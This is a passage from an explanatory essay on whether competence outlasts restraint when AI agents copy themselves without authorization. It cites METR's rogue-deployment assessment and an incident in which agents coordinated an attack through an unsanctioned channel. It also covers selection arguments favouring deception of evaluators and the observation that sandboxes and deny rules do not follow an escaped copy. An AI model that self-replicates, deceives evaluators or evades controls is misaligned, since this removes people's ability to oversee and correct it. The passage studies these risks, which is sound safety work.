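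Earlier evidence was weaker. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula et al., 2026) rated the evidence for autonomous replication "Speculative" because the two studies it reviewed pointed in opposite directions. The review covered systems only up to mid-2025, so the newer demonstration supersedes its rating of that ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that in laboratories, models showed rudimentary forms of abilities relevant to loss of control, but usually failed in basic ways or got caught.

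For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, looked at agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that these agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission, but not the means to make it highly robust. This conclusion does not mean that any agents started one. METR expected the plausible robustness of such deployments to increase substantially within months, so its conclusion may understate what the models of late 2026 could do.

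METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents in separate sandboxes coordinated an attack on another company on an unsanctioned message board. The incident shows that agents can pass on what they learn through channels their developers didn't intend, but it isn't a case of self-copying.

These findings don't show which traits would survive in a chain of unauthorized copies. The idea that competence would last while restraint faded is an inference from experiments on skills and compaction and from general arguments about selection.

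### Why competence might outlast restraint

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition will favor agents with weaker side constraints because they have more options. An agent with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" can do everything that an agent with the rule "never break the law" can do, and sometimes more. Companies would adopt the more successful agent, so its traits would spread even if nobody wanted a less law-abiding agent.

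This argument requires agents that already differ in how restrained they are, and inaccurate summaries could create such differences. As an example with invented rates, suppose every agent starts with a rule that restrains it, agents with the rule leave 5% fewer copies than agents without it, and no agent recovers the rule after losing it. If copying is perfect, every agent keeps the rule, because there are no less restrained agents for selection to favor. If each copy has a 95% chance of keeping the rule, only 23% of agents still have it after 20 generations. Even without selection against the rule, these copying losses would remove it from most agents, leaving 36% with it.

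Restraint doesn't always make an agent less successful. In one of the selection experiments, unsafe actions increased as written skills improved, but in DarwinX, rule-breaking fell sharply as the agent learned to do its tasks properly. Hendrycks' argument applies when breaking a rule gives an agent an advantage and the people or systems that choose agents don't penalize the agent for it.

Hendrycks also considers retention easy, since each generation only has to resemble the previous one in some way. Such resemblance is enough for selection to occur, but not for it to build complex abilities. Harris (2026) shows why in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, which models AI systems that design their own successors. In this model, average fitness, or reproductive success, can keep falling because a system's successors may be worse than it is.

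Harris then assumes that every system has at least some minimum chance of producing a "locked" copy, which starts a line of descendants just like the original. If fitness also has an upper limit, the population comes to consist mostly of systems with the highest fitness it can reach. Exact file copying makes the assumption about locked copies more plausible for agents, but descendants that inherit the same skill library must also use it in the same way, which depends on their model, notes and surroundings.

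In the same model, if deceiving human evaluators increases a system's fitness, selection favors deception as well as real capability. Harris suggests using objective tests instead of human judgment to decide which systems to reproduce. This safeguard assumes that people control the computing power, so it wouldn't work on agents that obtain computing power without permission.

Agents that pass on what they learn might also change faster than selection alone would allow. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) compares three kinds of evolution mathematically and finds that, when learning is effective enough, populations adapt faster if they inherit acquired improvements, and faster still if the agents also generate and select their own variants. Harmful changes could spread faster too. One core risk listed in *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) is that an agent's goals and values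 drift away from what people intended.

### Why the outcome may be different

An agent that spread to new machines would keep encountering unfamiliar software, and stored programs often fail when their surroundings change. Even occasional failures could end a lineage. In Harris's model, long-run success depends on the geometric mean of the average number of copies in each generation. Suppose the agents in a lineage leave two copies each while their programs work, but only 0.4 on average in the next generation, when the programs break. The population is multiplied by 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 over the two generations, so if this pattern repeats, the lineage dies out, even though the ordinary average is 1.2 copies.

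A capable model could avoid this by repairing its programs or writing new ones. Its competence would then depend mainly on its weights and less on exact copies of its old code.

Harmful goals could also fade if agents kept them in prose. A note about spreading to more machines could become vaguer each time a model rewrote it, and it might become milder, since the models in the telephone experiments tended to remove toxicity. This is only limited reassurance, because summaries keep the goal of a task more often than the limits on how to do it. Selection would widen that difference, because a lineage that loses the goal of copying itself stops spreading, while one that loses a restraint may spread more.

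Some of an agent's restraint is in its weights, which is the strongest objection to the simple view that competence lasts while restraint fades. If an agent copies its own model exactly, the copy has the same trained tendencies, such as refusing some requests or asking before a risky step. Rewriting a summary can't remove these tendencies, but it can remove the information that would have triggered them. A copy that has lost the note about deletions might still ask before deleting files, but it couldn't know that a user had also placed one folder off limits.

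Copying an agent's weights exactly also preserves its bad tendencies. If an agent has copied itself without permission, its training didn't prevent that in those circumstances, and its copies will have the same weakness. Inherited text can also weaken good tendencies without changing the weights, as the harmless microwave procedure did.

An agent may be unable to copy its weights if they are on a company's servers. It could still move its programs and notes to another model, but that model would have different habits. The new model might show more or less restraint, and the old programs might suit it poorly.

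Enforced rules are the trait that an unauthorized copy of an agent is least likely to keep. A deny rule or a sandbox belongs to the harness and machine where the agent was working, and the agent would have no reason to set it up again elsewhere. These controls can prevent the first unauthorized copy, but they can't restrain a copy running on a machine without them.
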